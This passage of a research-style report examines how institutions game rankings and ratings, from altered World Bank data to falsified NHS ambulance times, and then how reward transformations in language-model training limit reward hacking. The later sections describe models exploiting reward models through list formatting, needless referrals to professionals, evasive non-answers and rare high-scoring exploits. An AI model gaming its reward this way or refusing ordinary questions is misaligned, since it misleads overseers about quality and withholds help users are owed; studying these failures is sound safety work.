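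The World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* published the topic scores needed to do the same calculation for China. The geometric mean of China's scores was 64.1. Of the three topics that the team altered, starting a business scored above that mean, at 85.5, while getting credit and paying taxes scored below it, at 60.0 and 62.9. An extra point on any topic adds 0.1 to the arithmetic mean. It would have added about 0.075 to the geometric mean on starting a business, 0.107 on getting credit and 0.102 on paying taxes.

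The three changes together raised the average of ten topic scores by 0.8, so they added about eight points in total. At least five of these were on getting credit, because the team reconsidered the Chinese law on the index of legal rights, where a one-point change moves the credit score by five. The geometric mean, which is a concave rule, would then have risen by between 0.8 and 0.9, at least as much as the plain average did.

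How much a gain in points changes a country's rank depends on how close the other countries' scores are. Comparing China with two countries near it in the table shows how such a gain could have affected the ranking.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| China, as published | 65.3 | 64.1 |
| Botswana | 64.9 | 63.7 |
| China, corrected | 64.5 | 63.2–63.4 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 64.2 | 63.5 |

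The changes moved China past Botswana under the arithmetic mean and would have moved it past both countries under the geometric mean. This comparison covers only two countries, but it does not suggest that diminishing returns would have made the manipulation less worthwhile.

Under the geometric mean, China would have gained the most per point from a higher score for construction permits, which was only 47.3. An extra point there would have added 0.136 to its overall score, almost twice as much as an extra point for starting a business. The team that altered China's data chose entries it could defend if anyone asked. In the gaming model, this means that differences in the cost of faking, c, determined which scores it altered. A different aggregation rule would have changed the team's choice only if the extra reward had outweighed the extra risk of being caught.

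The incentive would have been far stronger for countries with a score of zero. Cabo Verde had no recorded insolvency cases of the kind that Doing Business measured, so it scored 0 on that topic. Its overall score was 56.2, but a geometric mean would have made it 0. A false score of 10 for insolvency would have raised the arithmetic mean by one point and the geometric mean from 0 to 50. A minimum score above zero would have reduced the jump.

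Columbia's component scores are not public, so only the direction of a geometric mean's effect is clear. Up to 96% of its faculty were in fact highly qualified, which was probably a strength, since Harvard and MIT each reported 91%. A geometric mean would have reduced the reward for reporting 100% instead. Columbia ranked second overall, but class size was probably one of its weaker components, since around 65% of its classes were small, compared with 70.1% at MIT and 68.6% at Stanford. A geometric mean would have increased the reward for inflating this figure. The reward would have increased most for the share of full-time faculty, where Columbia's true figure was the lowest of any university in the top 100, although that component's 1% weight would have kept the gain small.

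Counting patient care as spending on instruction raises the score under any rule that rewards such spending. No scoring curve could have made Columbia's ranking reflect how its transfer students fared, because none of the graduation figures included them.

The universities in Meho's study are the most favourable case for diminishing returns, because their output grew so much. Suppose a university scores 5 out of 100 for publications per member of staff, a measure weighted at 5.5%, and 30 on everything else. If its output grows by 965% with no change in staff, and its publication score rises in proportion, that score reaches about 53.

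| Increase in publication score | Gain in the weighted sum | Gain in the weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| First five points (5 to 10) | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| Last five points (48 to 53) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Whole increase (5 to 53) | 2.7 | 3.8 |

Under the geometric mean, the first five points of the surge raise the overall score about six times as much as the last five, which weakens the incentive to continue. But starting a surge also raises the score nearly four times as much as it would under the weighted sum, and the surge as a whole raises it more. A university that already scored 60 for publications would have less to gain from inflating them under the geometric mean than under the sum. Universities with little research to begin with would have the most to gain, whether they expanded it honestly or not.

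### What the cases cannot settle

These calculations show what the same fake figures would have earned under a different formula, but people who faced that formula might have faked different figures or none. To find out, researchers would need to compare additive and concave rankings that were otherwise alike, and these cases don't include such a comparison.

The rankings also differ in who controls the data. Columbia reported its own figures to U.S. News, which did little to check them. The World Bank's own managers had a reason to alter its results, so an outside audit of the countries would not have helped. Times Higher Education gets its publication data from Elsevier's Scopus database, which makes it harder to invent a paper but no harder to add an author to one.

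Rankings also differ in how much depends on them. Depo notes that the Netherlands and Britain have used international rankings to decide which graduates can apply for certain visas, so moving a few places can affect a university's appeal to foreign students. A concave index might have no known scandals only because less depends on it. Comparing the Human Development Index before and after its 2010 change of mean would not isolate the effect of the formula either, because UNDP changed the education and income indicators in the same year.

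Known cases are also a biased sample, because people can detect gaming only in figures they can check. Thaddeus found substantial discrepancies in every figure from Columbia's submission to U.S. News that could be compared with another source. Another 20% of the ranking, including faculty pay and alumni donations, was based on data with no other readily available source.

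## Gaming of ratings with caps, vetoes and minimum standards

U.S. News and the World Bank both let a strong component make up for a weak one. Governments that rate hospitals, schools and officials have often used a veto instead, so one bad result limits the overall rating however good the others are. If rankings were worth gaming because good results could offset bad ones, a veto should stop the gaming. England's health service, American schools and a Chinese safety programme have all used vetoes.

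### Star ratings in the English health service

From 2001 to 2005, the government rated NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals, ambulances and other health services, from zero to three stars each year. In the first year, according to Community Care, nine key targets decided whether a hospital trust got at least two stars. Another 12 measures only decided whether it got a third, so excellent results on them could not make up for failing the key targets.

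Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, give the rule for rating ambulance trusts in 2004–05. A trust got two penalty points for underachieving on a key target and six for significantly underachieving. Four points meant one star, and six or more meant none. One key target was to reach 75% of category A calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A trust that managed between 65% and 74% got two points. A trust below 65% got six points and therefore no stars, however well it did on other measures.

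Several smaller misses could have the same effect. Portsmouth's hospital trust got no stars in 2001–02 despite meeting six of its nine key targets, according to Public Finance's *More hospitals boost performance*. Six of the 12 hospital trusts that got no stars in 2001 lost their chief executives.

The table shows how many ambulance trusts met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 afterwards. Star ratings first covered these trusts in 2002.

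| Standard | Role in the star rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes | one of many lesser measures until 2004 | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
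| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Trusts improved most on the eight-minute target for category A calls, where those that failed badly lost all their stars. On less urgent calls, where failure had little or no effect on the rating, they did no better or got worse. This comparison is the closest the evidence comes to a test of the veto, because the same trusts faced all four standards in the same years. It can't isolate the veto's effect, though, because trusts had other reasons to put life-threatening calls first.

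Wales adopted the same eight-minute target without star ratings. When its ambulance service kept missing the target, the Welsh government lowered it to 65% and then 60%, but the service still missed it. England averaged at least 75% from 2003. Bevan and Hamblin attribute the difference to the damage a bad star rating did to a trust's reputation. But the English system combined publicity, threats to managers' jobs and a veto, so the comparison with Wales can't show how much the veto contributed.

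Hospitals also improved on their key targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients spending more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were using them. By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list for planned admission had been waiting more than a year, compared with 10% of those on lists in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The journalist Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, had "no doubt" that the approach worked in England by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

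### How trusts gamed the key targets

The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found the clearest gaming in ambulance trusts' records. It counted the calls each trust had recorded at each response time. In honest data, the count falls fairly smoothly as the times get longer. In about a third of trusts, it changed abruptly around eight minutes because staff had "corrected" times just over the limit. To test for this, the inspectors fitted a line to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the recorded number.

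They estimated that the most dramatic corrections raised a trust's performance by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. If these are percentage points, a trust that really reached 60% of category A calls in time could have passed the 65% limit through corrections alone. The London Ambulance Service, which started at about 40%, would have needed at least 19 points of real improvement to avoid a zero rating. It eventually reported 75.1% after carrying out a plan to improve the service. Trusts far below the limit seem to have been like the optimiser in the gaming model that soon runs out of easy tricks and can then raise its score only through real work.

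Trusts could also change which calls counted. Each trust decided for itself which calls were category A, and the share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Many staff alleged that control rooms were classifying calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time. The inspectors found hard evidence of this in only one case. But a 2006 audit found that six of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed the urgency of calls after the job was done.

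Hospitals facing the four-hour target brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured their performance. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

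The official figures therefore overstated the improvement. In 2004–05 they showed 96% of patients getting through accident and emergency within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. That was still up from 69% two years earlier, so the survey also suggests that waits got shorter.

Other trusts misreported the figure itself. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following incorrect procedures made some of the adjustments, while others appeared to be deliberate. The Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

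The worst documented harm came from neglecting patients whom no target covered. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. A veto on waiting times couldn't prevent this because the rating didn't count follow-up appointments, which were like the uncounted qualities in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the clinical quality of their adult critical care.

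### Every group of pupils must pass

The No Child Left Behind Act, which governed American schools from 2002 until Congress replaced it in 2015, included a veto based on the results of groups of pupils. Each state set a proficiency standard in reading and mathematics and a target share of pupils who had to reach it. The school as a whole and every large enough subgroup had to meet the target. Subgroups included pupils from each main ethnic group, poor pupils and pupils with disabilities. Apart from a concession for groups that were improving quickly, one group's failure in one subject was enough to fail the school, so good results among well-off pupils could no longer make up for bad results among poor pupils.

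Within each group, however, only the number of pupils above the proficiency standard mattered. Suppose the target is 60% and a group has 40 pupils, 22 of whom are proficient. Raising two more to proficiency would keep the whole school from failing. A pupil far below the standard could gain a full year of learning and still add nothing to the result, and so could a pupil already well above it.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, tested whether teachers responded to this incentive by studying how the scores of Chicago pupils of different abilities changed when the law took effect in 2002, and after the city introduced a similar system in 1996. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did not score higher in either subject, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of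 proficiency standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities.

Teachers' accounts are consistent with this. Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press report in which teachers were told to cross off the pupils who would never pass and those who would pass if tested the next day, and to work with the rest. Bellwether (2020) also lists a focus on pupils near the proficiency level among the unintended effects of such systems.

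Much of this isn't strictly gaming, because a borderline pupil who learns to read better has really improved. But the school's result rises by much more than its pupils' learning does, and the pupils who most needed help got none of the gain. The Chicago results are also about the proficiency cut-off, not the subgroup veto, so we can't tell from them whether the veto helped disadvantaged groups as a whole.

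The veto could be gamed in a different way, because a subgroup counted only if it had enough pupils, and each state chose the minimum. A minimum is useful because it stops a few pupils' bad day from failing a school, which is a risk when there are many tests. If a school has five subgroups and each has an independent 95% chance of meeting its target in each of two subjects, the school has only a 60% chance of passing all ten tests. But if the minimum is 40 and a school's only failing group has exactly 40 pupils, the school passes as soon as one of them is no longer in the group. States also had an incentive to set the minimum high, so that fewer subgroups could fail a school. The Associated Press calculated in 2006 that schools were leaving out the scores of nearly 2 million pupils when they reported progress by race. Those pupils still counted towards their schools' overall results, where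 other pupils' scores could offset theirs.

The research centre C-SAIL recommends replacing the single cut-off with an index that has as many performance levels as possible, and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their current level. A school would then get credit for progress at almost any point on the scale. This would bring back some compensation, since gains among strong pupils could offset losses among weak ones. A state could limit this by calculating the index separately for each subgroup and keeping each subgroup's veto over the school's rating.

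### Ceilings on accidental deaths in China

In 2004, the Chinese government gave each province ceilings for different kinds of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling could block officials' promotion. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) that, in every category, far fewer reported totals fell just above the ceiling than just below it.

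Fisman and Wang treat this sharp break as a sign of manipulation. Accidents are too unpredictable for any extra care officials took near the limit to produce it alone. The break doesn't show whether officials hid deaths, delayed reporting them or recorded them under another cause.

Some of the reported improvement may be real. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety, and Fisman and Wang suggest that incentives at the two levels of government reinforced each other. This is weaker evidence than the English patient survey, because the same incentives also gave city officials more reason to under-report deaths.

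The government also based each year's ceiling partly on the previous year's deaths, so a province with few deaths could expect a tighter limit. Bevan and Hood describe how the same arrangement led Soviet factory managers to exceed their production plans only slightly, even when they could easily have produced more. Fisman and Wang checked whether Chinese officials similarly inflated deaths to keep the next ceiling loose, and found no evidence that they did.

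In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman declined to call strong incentives either good or bad. He advised people who design incentives for safety inspectors to imagine being an inspector and to consider how they might manipulate the figures as well as how they might improve safety.

### A safety limit on American hospital ratings

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, has rated hospitals from one to five stars since 2016. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) describes the current method, which uses 52 measures in five groups. Safety, mortality, readmissions and patient experience each have a weight of 22%, and timely and effective care has 12%. CMS averages a hospital's standardised scores within each group, takes the weighted average of the group scores, and then sorts hospitals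 into five clusters.

Until recently, this was a fully compensatory rule, so a hospital in the worst quarter of the country for safety could still get five stars. CMS changed the method to prevent this. CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025), published on 21 November 2025, sets out two stages:

- In 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can get at most four stars.
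- From 2027, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety loses one star from whatever rating it would otherwise have had, but never drops below one star.

The 2027 rule replaces the cap, so no hospital can fall from five stars to three. CMS says the reduction is meant to hold hospitals to a higher standard of safety across all ratings. Neither rule applies to a hospital with fewer than three safety measures, because CMS considers so few measures an unreliable basis for a penalty.

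The cap affected only 15 of the 3,203 hospitals that CMS rated in 2026. The reduction would affect many more. CMS calculated from 2024 data that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while the reduction would have lowered the ratings of 459 (16%), according to Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026*. In July, CMS (2026) proposed a further change to the role of safety in the ratings, so the 2027 rule may differ from the one it published in 2025.

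Both rules are milder than the English one. An unsafe hospital can still get four stars if it does well enough on everything else, whereas an English ambulance trust that reached 64% of category A calls in time got no stars. The American limit is also relative, so however much safety improves, a hospital can leave the lowest quarter only if another takes its place. A hospital that exaggerates its safety record may therefore push an honest one into the lowest quarter.

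CMS finalized the rule only months before the 2026 ratings came out, so they are little evidence of how hospitals will respond to it. The experience of American schools suggests that hospitals might game the exemption. A hospital with poor results on all three of its safety measures would avoid the penalty if one of them no longer counted.

### What a veto changes

A veto stops an organisation from offsetting a failure in one component it covers with good results in another, but the organisation can still offset failures within a component. Critics alleged that some English ambulance trusts had moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where crews could reach more calls within eight minutes. Quick responses in towns would then have made up for slow ones in villages. An American hospital can likewise offset a terrible result on one safety measure with good results on the other seven,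 because CMS averages them.

The veto changes which component is worth exaggerating. A hospital might score high enough overall for five stars but fall just inside the lowest quarter for safety. Under the old method, it would have gained nothing by exaggerating its safety record, because it already had five stars. Now a slight exaggeration of that record would earn it a star, and exaggerating anything else would earn it nothing. A geometric mean also directs gaming towards weak scores, but the reward for each extra point changes gradually. With a veto, the reward jumps at the threshold, so the same extra point can change one organisation's rating and have no effect on another's.

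Real effort also goes mainly into fixing performance that falls below the minimum standard. New York State publishes hospitals' death rates after heart surgery and names those that do unusually badly. According to research that Bevan and Hamblin cite, the named hospitals worked to improve, while mediocre hospitals that were not named largely ignored the data. By 1992, New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state, although critics pointed out that surgeons had a reason to turn away the most difficult patients.

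A threshold can be worth having even if people game it. *Nonlinear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits* examines a firm that introduced a steeper pay scheme. Workers bunched their output around the thresholds and gamed the scheme in other ways, but the productivity gains were far larger than the losses from gaming. However, the firm wanted the output it was rewarding, so most ways of reaching a threshold benefited it, whereas altering a response time does nothing for a patient.

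Whether a veto does more good than harm therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to fake the decisive measure. That measure, which differs between organisations, needs the most careful auditing. Thresholds do make auditing easier, because auditors can start with the organisations that only just cleared one. The excess of calls recorded at eight minutes and the break at China's death ceilings both revealed manipulation. Under a smooth rule, the same amount of faking would have spread across the whole range of scores and left no such trace. Threshold gaming is therefore probably over-represented among known cases, so the number of scandals isn't evidence that vetoes cause more gaming than sums do.

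Gaming continued in England even after inspectors found it. They had identified the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, yet between April 2005 and July 2006 its control room staff changed the response times of nearly 600 category A calls. Bevan and Hood blame an "audit hole", meaning that many bodies inspected the health service but none systematically checked the data behind the ratings. The central government would have had to order such checks, but it also benefited from good results. Bevan and Hood recommend independent audits of the data, in-person visits and some randomness in when and how inspectors measure performance. Random checks, like the coin flip in the contracts of Ederer and colleagues, stop people from preparing only for the part that will count.

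Bevan and Hamblin would add a measure that is harder to fake, the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts start beating again. Faster ambulances should raise this share, but altering response time records would not. If a trust's reported response times improved while the share stayed the same, auditors would know to check that trust's records.

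## Reward transformations with diminishing returns in language-model training

The effect of diminishing returns on gaming is easier to study in language models than in university rankings, because nobody can rerun a ranking under a different formula to see which figures the universities would have faked. A developer can train two copies of a model on the same prompts, changing only the curve applied to the rewards, and compare the results.

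### The log-sigmoid transformation

A curve that flattens needs a level at which to flatten, and a reward model doesn't supply one because its zero point is arbitrary. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, by Zihao Wang and colleagues, gets around this by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt. A response counts as good if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the standard assumption about reward models, the probability of that preference is

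p = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward of the response and r_ref is the reward of the reference. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change p, because the constant cancels.

The aim is for the trained model to answer as the starting model would if someone kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, each response should then have a probability proportional to π₀ × p, where π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(u), where u is whatever reward the developer uses. The two match if u is the logarithm of p:

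u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

With a smaller β, the same reward raises p to the power 1/β, which selects for good responses more strictly.

The slope of this curve is 1 − p, the probability that people would prefer the reference. Another point of raw reward adds about 0.99 to u at five points below the reference, about 0.38 at the reference, and less than 0.01 at five points above it. The returns diminish because "good" is treated as yes or no, so a developer who valued improvement far beyond the reference would want a different curve.

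Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. The raw rewards differ by 2.3 points, so at β = 1 training on them multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10. Training on the log-sigmoid rewards multiplies those odds by 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell such responses apart. If it can't, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

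### Why the sum acts as a logical AND

With several rewards, the developer adds the transformed values. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the total is ln(p₁ × p₂ × …). If the judgements are independent, that product is the probability that the response is good on every property.

For example, suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on a plain sum favours neither. Under the log-sigmoid, the products of their win rates are 0.81 and about 0.45, so at β = 1 training favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

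The independence assumption concerns judgements of a single response, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still be related across responses. But suppose people are evenly split on whether a response is helpful and on whether it is harmless. If the same half judges it both helpful and harmless, the chance that it is good on both is 50%. If one half judges it helpful and the other half judges it harmless, the chance is zero. The formula gives 25% in either case.

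The sum is also less strict than a true AND. When a response is well below both references, the curve is almost straight, so a point gained on one reward makes up for a point lost on the other, as in a plain sum. A gain on the weaker reward counts for much more only when the response does well on one property and badly on the other. At five points above one reference and five below the other, a small gain on the weak reward raises the sum 148 times as much as the same gain on the strong one.

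### Training with the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference was a variation on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses to each prompt. Two larger models not used in the training evaluated the results.

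When each property was rewarded alone, the copies trained on transformed rewards won more often than those trained on raw rewards, at every distance from the starting model. Training on the transformed reward required a smaller β to reach the same distance, because moving further added little reward once the reward had flattened. Supporters of diminishing returns predict this local self-limitation.

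The transformation also made two shortcuts much less common. Models trained on raw rewards tended to format answers as lists, which the helpfulness model scored highly, and to tell people to consult a doctor, lawyer or therapist, which the harmlessness model scored highly.

When Wang and colleagues combined the two rewards, the transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards, and the margin was much larger when the models had moved far from their starting point. The transformed sum also did better without any training, when they drew up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest total. This kind of selection allows little gaming, so they attribute the gain there to the AND effect.

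In these combined tests, a response won if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. This criterion suited the log-sigmoid because it is close to what the transformed sum rewards. One of the judges was also trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

The reference was essential, but subtracting it without applying the curve made no difference. The theory predicts this, because shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the best policy. Applying the curve with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than the raw reward. A reference set too low flattens the reward while the model still has a lot to improve, and one set too high leaves the curve almost straight over the range that matters.

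### How far the model can favour an exploit

If an exploit scores 20 points above the reference and an honest response matches the reference, training on the raw reward at β = 1 multiplies the exploit's odds against the honest response by e^20, or about 485 million. Under the log-sigmoid, p is 0.5 for the honest response and almost 1 for the exploit, so the odds only double. An exploit scoring 200 points above the reference would do almost no better, because p cannot exceed 1.

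For other values of β, the ceiling is 2^(1/β), which is 1,024 at β = 0.1. An exploit that inflates n rewards at once has a ceiling of 2^(n/β). With three rewards at β = 0.1, the ceiling is more than a billion.

How much this matters depends on how rare the exploit was before training. Suppose the starting model produces it once in a million responses and otherwise matches the reference. After training to the optimum on a single reward, the exploit's share of responses would be as follows.

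| KL weight β | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 51% |
| 0.02 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The log-sigmoid transformation protects very well against gaming at β = 1 and not at all at β = 0.02. As β approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring response, and no increasing transformation changes which response that is. The log-sigmoid therefore makes gaming locally self-limiting at any fixed β, but not globally.

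A transformed reward limits an exploit more tightly when a good honest response is also available. If people prefer the honest response to the reference 99% of the time, the odds of the exploit relative to the honest response can rise by a factor of at most 1.1 at β = 0.1. If the honest response only matches the reference, that limit is 1,024. A transformed reward is therefore safest on prompts the model can already answer well, and gives the least protection on prompts where an exploit is the only way to score highly.

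### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A ceiling on each response's reward matters most if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that with heavy-tailed error, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, with no gain in true quality.

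Suppose the chance of a reward error above t is 1/t². Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A model that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Errors above a million are far rarer, but producing them in only one response in 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.00015. The more extreme the errors, the smaller the KL penalty for the same gain in reward. Quality doesn't improve because nearly all responses stay the same.

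Under the log-sigmoid, no error can raise a response's reward more than 0.69 above that of a response that matches the reference, so producing exploits 1% of the time adds at most 0.007 to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. But the limit has to apply to each response. If the developer limits only the average reward, the model does best by reaching the limit through rare exploits, because they add almost nothing to the KL penalty.

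Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as β falls towards zero, as long as quality itself has no upper limit. But independence is a demanding condition. In one of their counterexamples, the reward is correct on average at every level of quality and has errors only on middling responses. Selecting for higher and higher rewards then picks out middling responses whose errors inflate their rewards, and a strictly increasing transformation would not prevent this.

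Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, both on random strings of tokens and on a chat model's responses. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score highly. Giving the best string they found as 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The catastrophe was therefore not a realistic threat for these two models, although they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. Averaging several rewards would not necessarily help, since one extreme error can dominate the average.

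Limiting the reward can also distort it when extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would make the agent indifferent to the size of huge gains and losses. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so it has this problem only for gains.

### A threshold for each reward

A developer can stop optimizing a reward at the point where it ceases to be useful, instead of flattening it gradually. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question.

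They first trained the model on each of the two rewards alone and tracked quality with a separate set of automatic measures. As each reward increased, quality rose and then fell, and they took the turning point as that reward's threshold. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of thresholds differed from the two found separately, and training with that pair gave better results.

The constrained model then had to meet both thresholds while staying as close as possible to the starting model. The algorithm adjusts the weight on each reward during training, increasing it when the reward is below its threshold. Above the threshold, the weight falls to zero in one version, which works like a cap, and can become negative in the other, which works like a target. Both versions beat a fixed weighted sum, and the target did slightly better than the cap. Under the cap, the intent score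 kept rising past its threshold, which may explain the difference.

Satiation therefore worked, but only with well-chosen thresholds. Setting them 10% higher or lower reduced quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also found a way to search for the thresholds within a single training run, but it still required repeated checks of true quality, a weakness they acknowledge in all their methods. A developer who can measure true quality that often no longer has much of the original problem.

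Another risk is that the thresholds apply to average rewards while the model minimises its KL divergence, and these conditions most favour the rare exploits described by Kwa and colleagues. GPT-2 had no such exploits available because both scores have a maximum of 1, but an unbounded reward model might allow some. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a single learned reward model, using the most conservative threshold from several runs.

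### Steeper penalties for low scores

A curve with diminishing returns can flatten at the top, steepen at the bottom, or both. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested such curves on simple simulated agents before anyone tried them on language models. Their "soft maximin" rule adds the transformed scores so that the worst one counts most but the others still matter. In its most successful form, a positive score x becomes ln(1 + x) and a negative one becomes 1 − e^(−x), so a score of 3 counts as 1.4 and a score of −3 as −19.1.

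In one simulation, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and sometimes drops them. One channel rewards quick deliveries and another penalises bottles on the floor, while a hidden measure of performance deducts extra points for any bottle left behind. When dropped bottles broke, the soft-maximin agent did better during learning than an agent that put safety first up to a fixed threshold, though both eventually reached the same level. In a box-pushing puzzle, the soft-maximin agent did worse.

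In another simulation, agents collected food, drink and gold. When the researchers made gold 16 times as rewarding, the soft-maximin agent spent 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting it. An agent whose curve levelled off completely for high scores spent only 40. Smith and colleagues consider the soft-maximin agent better because it responds to a real opportunity, but it would respond the same way if the gold score were fake. The researchers left the effect on Goodhart's law to future work, so these experiments show how agents balance accurate channels, not how they behave when a channel can be gamed.

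Maura-Rivero and colleagues brought a similar curve to language models. Their transformation has a threshold τ, a curvature γ and a penalty slope b:

- above τ, the reward r becomes ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1
- at or below τ, it becomes b(r − τ)

The Inada transformation is named after the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people value goods. Under these conditions, the first unit of a good is infinitely valuable and later units eventually add almost nothing. The transformation has only the second property, because its slope is constant below a threshold.

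They chose τ = 0, γ = 1 and b = 2 after searching over a few settings, so a score of 3 counts as 1.4 and a score of −3 counts as −6. They applied the curve only to harmlessness and left helpfulness unchanged. The language model and both reward models were versions of Gemma 2B. A larger Gemma model compared the trained model's responses with those of a copy trained on the plain sum.

The transformed model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, excluding ties. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%. The plain-sum model had also learned some obvious tricks. When asked how to check whether a surge protector still works, it asked for clarification, added "I hope this helps!" with a smiley face, and said it was not a doctor. The transformed model suggested plugging the device in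 to see if it lights up.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues then removed each part of the curve in turn. The table shows how often the judge preferred the resulting model to the plain-sum model, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| No extra penalty for low scores | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| No flattening of high scores | 0.57 | 0.59 |

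Without the penalty for low scores, the model often avoided answering, and its helpfulness fell sharply. Without the flattening of high scores, it became slightly less harmless and more helpful, and the average of the two measures was a little higher than with the full transformation. The penalty therefore seems to have mattered more than the flattening, even though the flattening is what should discourage a model from inflating a score that is already good.

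This is only one small experiment, and part of the result is puzzling. Weakening the penalty for harmful answers should give a model less reason to avoid answering, but the model avoided answering more often. Maura-Rivero and colleagues don't explain why, and they found that their results were sensitive to the settings.

The Inada curve also protects less well than the log-sigmoid against a large exploit, because a logarithm has no upper limit. Training could raise the probability of an exploit scoring 20 points above the threshold, relative to a response at the threshold, by a factor of 21^(1/β). At β = 0.2, the value in this experiment, the factor is about 4 million, compared with 32 for the log-sigmoid. An exploit of the helpfulness reward would face no limit.

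### Bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared the log-sigmoid with several other methods and found that it performed worse than in the original experiments. They propose dropping the logarithm and using p itself as the reward, averaged over ten reference responses from the starting model. This reward runs from 0 to 1 and is steepest at the reference, where training begins.

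They trained Gemma 2 2B for one pass through the data with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, at β = 0.005. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared each trained model with the starting model, which by definition scores 50%.

| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
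| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
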